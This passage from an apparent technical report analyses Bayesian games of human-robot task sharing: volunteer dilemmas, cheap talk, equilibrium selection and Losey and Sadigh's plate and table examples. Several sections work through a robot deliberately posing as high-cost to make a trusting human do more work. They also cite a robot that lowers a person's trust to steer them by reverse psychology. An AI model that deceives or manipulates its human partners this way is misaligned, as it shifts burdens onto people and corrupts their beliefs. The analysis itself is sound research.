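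If the robot always fetches, the part always arrives, which is worth 2. The robot's average cost is 1/2, so the total is 1.5. This convention is also a Bayesian equilibrium. A human who expects the robot to go has no reason to make a second trip, and a robot that expects the human to stay gets 1 − c by going, which is never less than the 0 it would get by staying.

The best possible total comes from always sending the agent with the lower cost. The lower of the two costs exceeds x only if both do, which has probability $(1-x)^2$, so its mean is

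$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^2\,dx = \tfrac13,$$

and the total is 2 − 1/3, or about 1.67.

| Who goes | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff | Total | Equilibrium with private costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent with a cost below 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Always the robot | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Whoever loses a coin toss both can see | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Always the cheaper agent | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1.667 | No |

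A robot that always goes does better than the symmetric equilibrium, even though its rule ignores the costs. In the equilibrium, exactly one agent goes half the time, and it is always the one with the lower cost. A quarter of the time, both costs are above 1/2 and nobody goes, so the pair misses a benefit of 2 that the lower-cost agent could have provided at an average cost of 2/3. This lowers the expected total by 0.33. In the remaining quarter, both costs are below 1/2 and both agents go, so the higher-cost trip is wasted, which lowers the total by another 0.08. When the robot always goes, the only loss comes from trips the human could have made at a lower cost, and this averages 1/2 − 1/3, or 0.17.

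An agent that responds to its own cost is harder for its partner to predict. In this game, the resulting loss is greater than the gain from choosing a better agent for the task.

The game has many other equilibria. Each agent's best threshold is one minus the other's, so any two thresholds that add up to 1 form an equilibrium. If the robot's threshold is t, the total payoff is 1.5 − t(1 − t), which is lowest at the symmetric equilibrium, t = 1/2. The robot's own payoff across these equilibria is 1 − t + t²/2, which falls as t rises, and the human's payoff falls in the same way as the human's threshold rises. Each agent therefore prefers an equilibrium in which it rarely goes. A designer may be happy for the robot to make every trip, but a robot that cared only about its own payoff would prefer the symmetric equilibrium, where it gets 0.625 instead of 0.5.

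This continuum exists only because the part's value equals the highest possible cost. If the part is worth more, three equilibria remain: the symmetric one and the two in which the same agent always goes. If it is worth less, only the symmetric one remains, because an agent whose cost exceeds the part's value won't go even when nobody else will. For example, if the part is worth 0.5 to each agent, each goes only when its cost is below a third, and a convention that the same agent always goes would hold only if someone enforced it.

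Adding a third agent raises each agent's average payoff slightly, from 0.625 to 0.69. The symmetric threshold falls to 0.38, and nobody goes in 23.6% of cases. Battaglini and Palfrey, in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, find that welfare always rises with group size, both on average and for every type, even though the chance that somebody volunteers may go up or down.

### Would it help to talk first?

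Suppose each agent first announces its cost, and the one with the lower announcement goes. If both tell the truth, they get the full 1.67. But consider a robot with cost c facing a truthful human. If the robot announces r, it has to go with probability 1 − r, so its expected payoff is

$$1 - c\,(1-r).$$

The robot's payoff rises with its announced cost r, whatever its true cost, so it should always announce 1. An agent sharing a load has the same incentive to appear high-cost. If the human keeps believing the robot, the human makes every trip, and the robot gets 1 while the human gets 0.5. Their total of 1.5 is higher than in the symmetric equilibrium without messages, but the human's payoff is lower.

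A human who recognizes this will ignore the robot's announcement, so it will have no effect. Offering to go works no better. Suppose each agent says either "I'll go" or "not me", and a lone volunteer goes. An agent never does worse by saying "not me". If the partner volunteers, the agent stays and gets 1. If the partner also declines, the agent can still go and get 1 − c, the same as if it had volunteered. A low-cost agent therefore has no reason to volunteer.

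Messages can help even when they contain no information about costs. Suppose each agent picks heads or tails at random, and both announce their picks at the same time. The robot goes if the picks match, and the human goes if they differ. Neither agent can improve its odds while the other picks at random, and the one that has to go is willing to because the other is staying. The total is 1.5, as with any fair coin toss.

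Getting agents to reveal their costs is hard in general. In *The multiple-volunteers principle*, Goldlücke and Tröger study groups that have to give one member an unpleasant task and cannot pay for it. If members care only about avoiding the task themselves, no rule can get them to reveal anything about their costs. They point out that in volunteer games where the task may go undone, people volunteer because of that threat. Likewise, low-cost agents in the fetch game go because the part might otherwise not arrive. A rule that guarantees delivery removes their reason to reveal a low cost, so learning anything about costs requires accepting the failures in a quarter of cases.

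The result changes if agents care at least a little about who does the job. Under one simple rule for two agents, a lone volunteer goes, and a coin toss decides if both or neither volunteer. Volunteering then raises an agent's chance of having to go by one half, whatever its partner does, and lowers the partner's chance by the same amount. An agent that gives its partner's cost a weight of α relative to its own should volunteer when its own cost is below α/2. In the fetch game with α = 1 for both agents, this rule gives a total of 1.625, close to the best possible.

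Engineers can set α = 1 for the robot, but they can't set the person's α. A person with α = 0 never volunteers, but the robot still volunteers whenever its cost is below 1/2. The total is then about 1.56, which is better than a fixed convention. So it can be enough for one of them to care about the other's cost.

For groups of three or more, Goldlücke and Tröger recommend asking for more volunteers than the task needs. Under their two-volunteers rule, a volunteer gets the task only if at least two people volunteer. Otherwise it goes to someone who didn't volunteer, so holding back is risky. They prove that this rule always has a symmetric Bayesian equilibrium in which every type does better than under random assignment. The rule must be binding, though, because it may assign the task to someone who didn't volunteer.

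Messages are more useful when both agents have to contribute, as with the table in the opening example, because the task then fails if either declines. Costa and Moreira (2012), in *On the Limits of Cheap Talk for Public Good Provision*, study two players who decide how much to pay towards a joint project, each knowing only its own value for it. To illustrate their model, suppose each value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the project costs 1.2. Without messages, the only equilibrium is for both to pay nothing. With yes-or-no messages, each can say yes if its value is above 0.6, and pay 0.6 if both say yes. The project then goes ahead 16% of the time, which is half of the cases in which it would be worthwhile. Costa and Moreira prove that more detailed messages would not raise that chance in any truthful equilibrium, because players with high values would understate them to pay less.

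In their laboratory experiment, people contributed to the project even without messages. Messages did not make the project more likely to go ahead, but they reduced wasted contributions. Two other experiments used groups of three where the project needed two contributors. *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1991) found that behaviour without messages fitted the equilibrium well. Players who could exchange yes-or-no messages responded strongly to the ones they received but were less systematic in what they sent. In *How Cheap Talk Enhances Efficiency in Public Goods Games* (2015), free text chat brought significant gains, but yes-or-no messages and numbers did not. Perhaps people use chat to settle who does what, which is hard to do with a number.

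### Which convention is the person following?

A convention helps only if both agents follow the same one. If the robot thinks fetching is the human's job and the human thinks it is the robot's, neither goes and both get 0. If each thinks the job is its own, both always go, and their total payoff is 1. Either mistake leaves them worse off than in the symmetric equilibrium.

Bansal and colleagues built their pick-and-place planner for this problem of equilibrium selection. In their simulated workspace, two jointed arms move over the same flat surface. The robot's program generates seven routes to the goal for each arm. Each arm can also stand still, so it has eight possible plans, and together the arms have 64 pairs of plans. The program simulates every pair and sets each arm's cost to the time it takes to finish, or to infinity if the arms collide. It then finds all the Nash equilibria and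 discards any that are worse for both arms than another equilibrium.

The program gives each remaining equilibrium two probabilities. The first is based on a social norm that favours letting the arm with the shortest clear path go first. The second is based on whether the person tends towards equilibria that favour themselves or ones that favour the robot, which the program infers by comparing their movements so far with each equilibrium. The program multiplies the two probabilities, picks the most likely equilibrium, carries out the first part of the robot's plan and starts again.

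Bansal and colleagues compared this adaptive robot with three others. A defensive robot planned for the worst the human might do, which often meant waiting. A selfish robot followed the equilibrium that was best for itself, and a third used only the norm. Each robot did 30 trials with a simulated human whose behavior was defensive, selfish or norm-following. The main measure of safety was how often the simulation had to halt the arms to prevent a collision. The defensive robot caused the fewest stops but was the slowest. The adaptive robot was about as fast as the selfish one and caused fewer stops than either the selfish or the norm-only robot.

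The results were different in a pilot with six people, who steered one arm with a gamepad. Each did six trials with the defensive, selfish and adaptive robots. The defensive robot took 36.2% longer than the selfish one to complete the whole task, and the adaptive robot was also faster than the defensive one, as Bansal and colleagues had predicted. They had also predicted that the adaptive robot would cause fewer collisions than the selfish one, but it had the most safety stops of the three. They ran no significance tests because the sample was so small, so these findings are tentative.

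They offer two explanations. The first is that people may have learned to work around a robot that always did the same thing, and found it harder to adjust to one that was adjusting to them. Over repeated trials, safety stops became rarer with the defensive and selfish robots, but with the adaptive robot they first increased and then levelled off. The second is that the robot could act faster than a person with a gamepad, so people may have found it easier to let the selfish robot finish first.

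The first explanation fits the fetch game, where a predictable partner can be more useful than a responsive one. It would also explain why the adaptive robot looked better in simulation, since the simulated humans did not learn from one trial to the next. Bansal and colleagues doubt that people would want a coworker that keeps making them wait, even if this explanation is right.

The planner solves for Nash equilibria of a game with known payoffs, and applies Bayes' rule only to the choice among them. It assumes that the person, like the robot, wants to finish quickly without a collision. If a person hangs back because they find the arm frightening, the planner leaves out that private cost and would infer that they prefer equilibria that favour the robot. This inference might predict their next move well enough but, like an estimated control law, it could wrongly predict how they would respond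 if the robot slowed down.

*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* takes the same approach to people and robots crossing paths. With two agents there are two kinds of equilibrium, and whoever passes first has a slightly lower cost. With three agents there are eight kinds. The robot tracks a sample of equilibria and gives more weight to those that match the movements it sees. It follows the most likely one rather than an average, because averaging several sensible paths usually produces a path nobody would take.

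In 100 simulated runs with three agents, this robot lowered everyone's costs compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. The equilibria are approximate Nash equilibria, checked only against small changes of strategy. Everyone's objectives are again known. The simulated humans had agreed on an equilibrium among themselves beforehand, so the runs could not show whether real people would adjust to the robot while it was adjusting to them.

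### Choosing goals, sharing supplies and dividing work by talking

Where the partner's payoffs are uncertain too, there are models of task allocation, but few of them solve for a Bayesian equilibrium.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Ad-hoc Coalitions in Human-Robot Societies* (Chakraborti, Meduri and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot who have no prior agreement to work together. In the example, a search-and-rescue site has two medical kits. A human commander wants to treat casualties in one room, and the robot has a delivery to make there. If both plan to use the same kit, one of the plans fails, but as a team they might do both jobs at lower cost. Each agent's action is its choice of goal, and its payoff is the reward for that goal minus the cost of the plan, which depends on what the other agent does.

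With full information, this game may have no equilibrium in which each agent settles on one goal. Such an equilibrium always exists if the robot limits how much it will give up to help. The robot then picks the goal it would choose on its own, and the human picks the best response.

The Bayesian version has one-sided uncertainty, in that the human doesn't know the robot's type, which here is the way it plans. The robot may pursue only its own goal, plan jointly with the human, just avoid conflicts over the kits, or help when it gets the chance. Chakraborti and colleagues state conditions for an equilibrium but don't solve an example or run an experiment. Their conditions differ from the standard ones because the robot chooses a single goal by averaging over all its possible types, as if it didn't know its own.

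*A Resource Allocation Game and its Equilibrium Strategies* (Lee, 2026) solves for equilibria when players divide a resource rather than tasks. Two players each need a private amount of the resource, such as time on a shared machine. Each requests an amount, and a controller fills the smaller request first. It then fills the larger request in full if enough is left, and otherwise gives that player nothing.

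A request for up to half the supply always succeeds, so players with small needs ask for exactly what they need. Asking for more than half risks getting nothing. In some equilibria, players whose needs exceed a certain level all make the same capped request, so types separate below the cap and pool at it. In other equilibria, one player makes honest requests again over a range above the cap, then caps again. Requests still carry some information because a large one may fail, whereas exaggerating a cost in the fetch game carries no penalty. Lee's results are mathematical and numerical, with no robots or human participants.

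In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026), agents divide up work by talking in a simulated kitchen where new orders keep arriving. Each agent keeps a belief about who is doing which job and updates it from the actions it can see and what its partner says. A large language model supplies the probability of each sentence under each possible division of work. An agent speaks when it becomes too unsure about who is doing what.

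Talking made little difference when the agents could see the whole kitchen. When their view was limited, silent agents took an average of 18 time steps longer, or about 58%, than agents that used the same method and talked. Agents that relied on a language model alone did not complete any of the test configurations. Each configuration had only six runs, sending messages carried no penalty, and every message arrived.

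Groholski and colleagues treat a sentence as honest evidence of what the speaker is doing, without solving for an equilibrium. They can assume honesty because their agents share a goal and so have no reason to mislead each other. With private costs, that assumption would no longer be safe, as the announcements in the fetch game show.

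## How does the robot's best action change with its model of the human?

An agent in the fetch game has no reason to believe a partner who announces a high cost. People may be more willing to believe what they see a partner do. If a robot is sent for two plates and returns with one, the person will probably conclude that two are hard for it to carry. A robot that can predict this may bring one plate on purpose. Its best action therefore depends on how it expects the person to interpret its behaviour.

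Losey and Sadigh answer this question for their game with one-sided uncertainty, in which only the human is unsure of the other's reward weights. The human's belief about the robot's weights, $\theta_r$, starts as the prior and can change with every action the robot takes. At each step, both agents see the task's state and then act at the same time. Each tries to maximize its own total reward over a fixed number of steps, and their rewards may differ.

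### Four models of one human

Let $u_r$ and $u_h$ be the agents' whole sequences of actions, and $R_r$ and $R_h$ their total rewards. The robot always picks the actions that are best for it given what it expects the human to do. Its models of the human differ in the problem it thinks the human is solving.

| Robot's model | The robot maximizes | The human maximizes, according to the robot |
|---|---|---|
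| Conservative | $R_r\big(u_r,\,u_h^{N}(\theta_r);\,\theta_r\big)$ | $R_h\big(u_r^{N}(\theta_r),\,u_h\big)$ |
| Optimistic | $R_r\big(u_r,\,u_h^{O}(\tilde\theta_r);\,\theta_r\big)$ | $R_h\big(u_r^{N}(\tilde\theta_r),\,u_h\big)$ |
| Trusting human | $R_r\big(u_r,\,u_h^{T}(b);\,\theta_r\big)$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\,R_h\big(u_r^{N}(\theta),\,u_h\big)$ |
| Rational human | $R_r\big(u_r,\,u_h^{B}(b);\,\theta_r\big)$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\,R_h\big(u_r^{B}(\theta),\,u_h\big)$ |

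The superscript $N$ marks the Nash equilibrium strategies of the game with known objectives. The human's belief over robot types is $b$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}$ is the average over those types weighted by $b$. Every line also depends on the human's weights, $\theta_h$, which are omitted to save space.

A conservative robot expects the human to respond to its true objective, $\theta_r$. An optimistic robot replaces $\theta_r$ with $\tilde\theta_r$ in the human's problem, and it can set $\tilde\theta_r$ to any value without providing evidence.

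With a trusting human, an average over the belief b replaces the value the robot chose. The robot can now change the human's belief only by acting. The human still expects each type of robot to play $u_r^{N}$, the action a conservative robot of that type would take.

When the human is rational, $u_r^{B}$, the strategy the robot actually follows, replaces $u_r^{N}$. The human knows that this strategy already takes the human's belief into account.

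This last substitution makes the problem much harder. Against a trusting human, the robot can first compute the Nash strategy for every type, then the human's response, and then its own best action. Against a rational human, it can't work in sequence, because solving either agent's problem requires the solution to the other's.

In earlier models, the human often had more information. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes approximations in which the person sees the robot's planned movements and picks the best response to them. It also covers people who must infer the robot's objective, so the robot's actions change their beliefs as well as their next move. At that stage, the robot communicated only because its designers had added a reward for communicating. The hope was that communication would emerge from the robot's own objective once it had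 a better model of the person, as happens in Losey and Sadigh's trusting model.

Changing only the robot's model of the human can make the robot manipulative in other settings too. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulates a robot that gives a person advice. If the robot assumes that a distrustful person does the opposite of what it suggests, it may deliberately lower the person's trust and then suggest the opposite of what it wants them to do. To prevent this, the paper proposes an extra reward for gaining trust.

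### Carrying plates

Losey and Sadigh compare the four models in a small example. A robot and a human set a table in two steps, and each can bring zero, one or two plates per step. At the end, each gets one point for every plate on the table, no matter who brought it. An agent loses $\theta u^2$ points for bringing u plates in one step, so bringing two plates loses four times as many points as bringing one. If both carry plates in the same step, both incur an unlimited penalty, so only one of them can carry at a time. The value of $\theta$ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the human.

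An agent that carries alone for one step gets 1 − θ for one plate and 2 − 4θ for two. The second plate is worth bringing if

$$2-4\theta > 1-\theta, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \theta < \tfrac13.$$

An agent whose cost is between 1/3 and 1 should bring one plate, and an agent whose cost is above 1 should bring none. Both agents in the example could sensibly bring two.

When both costs are below 1/3 and both agents know it, Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does the carrying. It brings two plates each step and gets 4 − 8 × 0.2 = 2.4. The human does nothing and gets 4.

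Now suppose the human doesn't know the robot's cost. If the robot brings one plate in the first step, it looks like a robot whose cost is between 1/3 and 1. The human then brings two plates in the second step while the robot rests. The table ends up with three plates, and the robot has paid for only one of them. This is better for the robot than carrying all four if

$$3-\theta_r > 4-8\theta_r, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \theta_r > \tfrac17.$$

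A robot with a cost of 0.2 is above this threshold, so it gains by acting like a higher-cost type. It loses one point for the missing plate but saves 1.4 points of effort.

| Robot's model | Human's prior | Robot's plates | Human's plates | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | None needed | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | None needed | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
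| Rational human | Uniform | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting human | Uniform | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational human | Mostly low costs | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting human | Mostly low costs | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

That robot plans for the optimistic rewards but may not get them. It sets $\tilde\theta_r$ above 1 so that the human expects no help and brings every plate. A robot that models the human as trusting assumes that the human must first see evidence, so it uses one plate to persuade them.

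The robot has more reason to pose when the task is longer. Suppose the task has T steps and one modest first step is enough to make the human carry for the rest. The robot then gets $1-\theta_r+2(T-1)$ by posing and $T(2-4\theta_r)$ by carrying everything, so it poses if its cost $\theta_r$ is above $1/(4T-1)$. This threshold is 1/7 with two steps and 1/39 with ten. At ten steps, almost any robot with a positive carrying cost would pose.

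### Why the prior decides whether posing works

A trusting human who sees the robot stop at one plate concludes that its cost is between 1/3 and 1. A rational human knows that a robot with a cost from 1/7 to 1/3 might also stop at one plate to make its cost seem higher. In Losey and Sadigh's account, the human takes over if they estimate that the robot's cost is above 1/3.

The example uses a uniform prior from 0 to 1.5. After one plate, the trusting human's estimate is 2/3, the midpoint of 1/3 and 1, and the rational human's is 4/7, the midpoint of 1/7 and 1. Both estimates are above 1/3, so both humans take over and each get 2 points. The rational human knows that a robot that brings one plate has a 2/9 chance of being a poser, but this chance is too small to change what they do.

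Under the other prior, most robots have low costs. Losey and Sadigh call it a Boltzmann distribution with parameter 0.1. If this means that the density falls off exponentially as $e^{-\theta/0.1}$, the mean cost of a robot somewhere between c and 1 is

$$c + 0.1 - \frac{1-c}{e^{(1-c)/0.1}-1}.$$

The last term is tiny for the relevant values of c, so the estimate is roughly c + 0.1. Setting c = 1/3 gives 0.43 for the trusting human, as in the paper. Setting c = 1/7 gives 0.24 for the rational human, compared with 0.22 in the paper. Both values are below 1/3, so the rational human leaves the carrying to the robot either way.

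Posers now make up 85% of the robots that would bring one plate, since robots with costs between 1/7 and 1/3 are far more common than robots with costs above 1/3. The trusting human overlooks posers and thinks that only robots with costs of at least 1/3 would bring one plate, so their estimate can't fall below 1/3 under any prior. That is why the trusting rows of the table are identical. The rational human's estimate depends on the prior, and with exponential priors of this kind it exceeds 1/3 when the parameter is above about 0.2.

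It is still unclear how a rational human should respond to a single plate. If the human ignores single plates, robots have no reason to pose. But if no robot poses, a single plate is reliable evidence again, and the human should believe it.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar chain of suspicion between a buyer and a seller. The buyer picks one of two fruits at different distances while the seller watches. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. A naive buyer picks the fruit that is most worth the walk. If the buyer walks eight steps for an apple, a seller who takes this choice at face value concludes that the apple is worth at least eight to the buyer and charges almost that much.

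A buyer who foresees this takes a nearby apple it doesn't much like, to get a lower price on the orange. A seller who expects this deception ignores the choice of a very near apple, but treats the choice of a distant one as stronger evidence than before. A buyer who reasons one level further can do little to deceive the seller.

The same method of climbing level by level resolves the puzzle about plates. Start with the prior that favours low costs:

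1. Conservative robots bring one plate if their cost is between 1/3 and 1, and a trusting human believes them.
2. Robots with costs above 1/7 therefore start to pose. A human who expects this estimates 0.24 after a single plate and doesn't take over.
3. A single plate no longer gets a robot any help, but bringing no plates still might, because the human thinks that only robots with costs above 1 would do that. A robot that brings nothing and is then relieved gets 2, which is more than 4 − 8θ if its cost is above 1/4.
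4. A human who expects this estimates the cost of an idle robot at 0.35. This is just above 1/3, so the human still takes over.

Neither agent then has a reason to change its strategy, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium. The robot in the example has a cost of 0.2, which is below 1/4, so it brings two plates in both steps, as Losey and Sadigh report. A robot with a cost of 0.3 would also deceive the rational human, but by bringing nothing.

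No robot brings exactly one plate in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the human should think if one does. A sensible human could consider only the robots that would gain from bringing one plate if it made the human take over. Those robots have costs between 1/7 and 1, which gives the estimate of 0.24 and keeps the human from taking over.

People may not reason this many levels deep. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels. Each agent in their model assumes that its partner reasons exactly one level below it, and they warn that reasoning at a high level can backfire when the partner is naive. In the plate game, a suspicious human paired with a conservative robot whose cost is 0.5 would refuse to relieve it, even though the robot's single plate accurately signaled its cost.

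### Whose job is it to carry?

The results for the plates also depend on which equilibrium the agents follow. If the robot is going to bring two plates in a step, the human's best action is to bring none, because anything else triggers the penalty. The robot's best action is likewise to bring none if the human is going to bring two, so both arrangements are Nash equilibria of a single step, even when the agents know each other's costs.

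Bansal and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that their pick-and-place task always has an equilibrium. One arm takes its fastest route, and the other takes the best route that avoids it. Since a collision has infinite cost, neither arm can lower its cost by changing its route.

With known costs of 0.2 and 0.25, the agents can combine the two arrangements in different ways over two steps:

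| Who carries | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, both times | 2.4 | 4 |
| The human, both times | 4 | 2 |
| One agent, then the other | 3.2 | 3 |

All of these are equilibria. If the human carries both times, the rewards are those the optimistic robot plans for, without any deception. So the robot's reward can range from 2.4 to 4 depending only on which equilibrium the two agents play. That difference of 1.6 points is larger than the 0.4 points the robot gains by misleading a trusting human.

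Losey and Sadigh say that the robot carries if both costs are below 1/3. The rows with a single plate also require the human to wait in the first step and take over in the second. Waiting is easy to justify. The average cost under the uniform prior is 0.75, well above 1/3, but two thirds of robots have costs below 1 and might carry something, so a human who carried too would risk the unlimited penalty.

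The human's reason for taking over is weaker. Bringing two plates in the second step is worth 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1 to them. If the robot carried again and really had a cost above 1/3, it would bring one plate, which is also worth 1 to the human, so a trusting human is indifferent. A rational human with the uniform prior would prefer the robot to carry, because 2/9 of the robots they might face would bring two plates, making the average value 1.22. They take over only because the robot will stand aside under this convention.

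If the convention were that a robot that carried once also carries the next time, a robot with a cost of 0.2 would do worse by bringing one plate, getting 3 − 5 × 0.2 = 2 instead of 2.4. Taking turns also removes the robot's reason to pose as weak. If the human carries in the second step whatever the robot did in the first, the robot may as well bring two plates. The robot then gets 3.2 and the human gets 3, compared with 2.8 and 2 when the robot poses. As in the fetch game, a rule that ignores costs can work better than one that depends on them, in this case because the robot gains nothing by looking weak.

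A social norm might settle who carries, but not every norm does. The one Bansal and colleagues use favours the equilibrium in which the better-off agent does best. Here that agent gets 4 whether the robot or the human does all the carrying, so the norm ranks those two outcomes equally. Under a norm of maximizing the combined reward, the robot would carry, because its effort penalty is slightly lower. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* would leave the choice to the human and have the robot infer that choice, so the robot would probably carry everything.

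Agents that can communicate might agree on who carries. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (Probine, 2026) treats when to communicate as a decision that a team makes to rule out poor equilibria. In the plates example, communicating would be useful before the first step, because by the second the robot has already left a plate in the kitchen.

Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that real partners may settle on different equilibria, and that a complete solution would have to allow for this. Their example supports the claim that if the convention is to relieve robots that seem weak, a robot with a moderately low cost will seem weak when the human's prior allows it.

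### Treating the human's belief as part of the state

Losey and Sadigh show that planning against a trusting human is a problem for one agent. Robots usually handle such problems as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The number of plates on the table isn't a sufficient state here, because the human's next move also depends on what they think of the robot. Losey and Sadigh therefore use the state

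$$s = (x,\ \theta_h,\ b),$$

where x is the physical state and b is the human's belief.

To predict the human's move in a given state, the robot finds the Nash strategy for each type it might have been. It averages over those types using b, works out the human's best plan, and uses the next action in that plan as its prediction. It then updates x with the physics of the task and b with the human's learning rule, while $\theta_h$ stays the same. The learning rule need not be Bayes' rule. In Losey and Sadigh's table-pushing simulations, for example, the human has a single estimate of $\theta_r$ and adjusts it slightly after each push.

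For the plates, the robot can work backwards from the second step. If the human thinks the robot's cost is below 1/3, the robot will have to carry, and the second step is worth 2 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.2 to it. If the human thinks the cost is higher, the human will carry, and the step is worth 2. The robot adds this to what it gets in the first step:

| Plates in the first step | First step | What the human infers | Second step | Total |
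|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | Cost below 1/3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | Cost between 1/3 and 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 0 | Cost above 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

Bringing two plates would be best if only the first step mattered. Bringing one is best overall because it shifts the human's belief far enough while giving up little reward in the first step. An optimistic robot that brought this human no plates would get a reward of 2, which is half of what it had planned for and less than a conservative robot gets.

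Control engineers call a system underactuated if it has fewer controls than things to be controlled. Losey and Sadigh apply the term here because the robot directly controls only its own plates and moves the human's indirectly by changing b.

This method works because a trusting human interprets actions using the Nash strategies, which are fixed regardless of what the robot decides. A rational human's interpretation changes with the robot's strategy. Under the prior that favours low costs, a single plate implies an average cost of 0.43 if only honest robots bring one and 0.24 if posers do too. The robot therefore can't calculate how its plate will change the human's belief until it has decided what each of its types would do.

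Milzman and Maity face the same problem in their pursuit-evasion game. They keep it manageable by allowing the player who doesn't know the opponent's type only three beliefs: the prior, certainty that the opponent is one type, or certainty that it is the other. They also restrict the informed player's strategies so that the uninformed player never has to interpret a move that neither type should make.

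A robot can use the same kind of state to teach a person. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) include a person's understanding of a task in the state. In one case, this is the person's idea of how much a robot arm lags behind their commands. The researchers record people controlling an unfamiliar robot and train a neural network to predict how people's understanding changes, rather than assuming a rule for how they learn. The planning problem is too large to solve exactly, so the robot learns a policy through reinforcement learning on experience simulated with this model.

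Such a robot's reward determines how it changes people's beliefs. The teaching robot is penalized for the gap between the person's understanding and the truth, and for overriding the person's commands. It corrected simulated learners' understanding faster than they learned alone, and in all but one setting it then stopped intervening. The plate-carrying robot is not rewarded for being understood correctly, so it moves the person's belief in whichever direction saves it effort.

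*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) criticizes methods in which the robot's model of how people respond never changes. It places Losey and Sadigh's method in a group of these that treats the human as choosing the best response to the robot's actions. The formula for that group has no term for the human's belief, so it fits the conservative robot better than the trusting model. But the criticism also applies to the trusting model, because the rule for updating the human's belief stays fixed even as the belief changes. A real person's rule might change. For example, someone who caught the robot posing yesterday might interpret today's single plate differently.

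In Sagheb and colleagues' framework, the robot continually estimates the human's strategy, which is a hidden part of the state, and how that strategy changes from one interaction to the next. This makes planning harder, but the robot does not have to assume a single model of how people learn.

### One push with each model

The one-push load example shows what the four models imply when the human can't observe anything before acting. Suppose both agents have an effort cost of 1. If both know these costs, each pushes 1/3 and incurs a cost of 0.222.

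An optimistic robot picks the value of $\tilde\theta_r$ that makes the human push hardest. In the Nash equilibrium for that value, the human pushes

$$u_h = \frac{1}{2+1/\tilde\theta_r},$$

which rises towards 0.5 as $\tilde\theta_r$ grows. The robot therefore wants the human to think that pushing is prohibitively expensive for it. The human then expects no help and pushes 0.5. The robot's true cost is still 1, so its best response is to push (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. A quarter of the job remains undone. The robot pays 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and the human pays 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125.

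For the trusting and rational models, suppose the human believes the robot is equally likely to be type 1 or type 5. The table, calculated for this report, also includes a human who sees the robot's push before choosing their own, as in the earlier models where the person knows the robot's plan. All the costs are those that result if the human behaves as the robot expects.

| What the robot assumes about the human | Human's push | Robot's push | Robot's cost | Human's cost |
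|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's effort cost (conservative) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Will believe any effort cost (optimistic) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Trusting | 0.394 | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.247 |
| Rational | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.250 |
| Sees the robot's push first | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.320 |

The optimistic robot's advantage comes from a push the human didn't expect. If the human knew the robot would push 0.25, they would push only 0.375. A robot whose push is visible has to reduce it to 0.2 to get the human to push 0.4, and its advantage is much smaller.

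The optimistic outcome has a slightly lower combined cost than the Nash equilibrium, 0.438 against 0.444. Both agents push too little when they know each other's costs, and the misled human partly corrects this by pushing more, which raises their own cost. With the plates, the optimistic plan lowers the combined reward from 6.4 to 6 because it moves all the work to the agent with the higher cost.

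A human can act as an optimistic robot hopes without being gullible. To simplify their calculations, Tian and colleagues assume that a person plans as if the robot were applying no force. A type 1 human who did this would also push 0.5, without forming any view of the robot's effort cost.

The trusting and rational models hardly differ in this example. The trusting human expects an average push of 0.212 from the robot, and the rational human expects 0.2. The rational human realizes that the robot knows the human is unsure of its type, and will therefore push 0.300 instead of 0.333 if it is type 1, and 0.100 instead of 0.091 if it is type 5, which lowers the average. So the rational human pushes slightly harder, and the robot does slightly better with them, by 0.004. With only one push, neither human can learn from the robot's behaviour before acting, so the robot has no chance to mislead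 them.

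## Who gains when the robot counts on the human's trust?

When a task takes more than one push, the robot has a chance to mislead the human. Losey and Sadigh simulated such a task, in which the human watches the robot push a table and keeps updating an estimate of the robot's effort cost. The robot that counted on the human's trust began by dragging the table the wrong way, which lowered both agents' costs. With the plates, the same kind of planning made the human worse off. Whether the human gains or loses depends largely on how wrong they initially were about the robot.

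### Dragging the table away

The table starts one metre short of the goal and moves along a line. In each half-second step, its position p and velocity v change according to

$$p^{t+1} = p^t + \Delta v^t, \qquad v^{t+1} = \Big(1-\frac{c\Delta}{m}\Big)v^t + \frac{\Delta}{m}\big(u_r^t+u_h^t\big),$$

where Δ is 0.5 seconds, the mass m is 0.5 kg and the friction constant c is 1 newton-second per metre. With these values the term in brackets is zero, so the table doesn't glide. A one-newton push moves it half a metre, and then it stops.

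The agents have ten seconds, or twenty steps. Each agent pays

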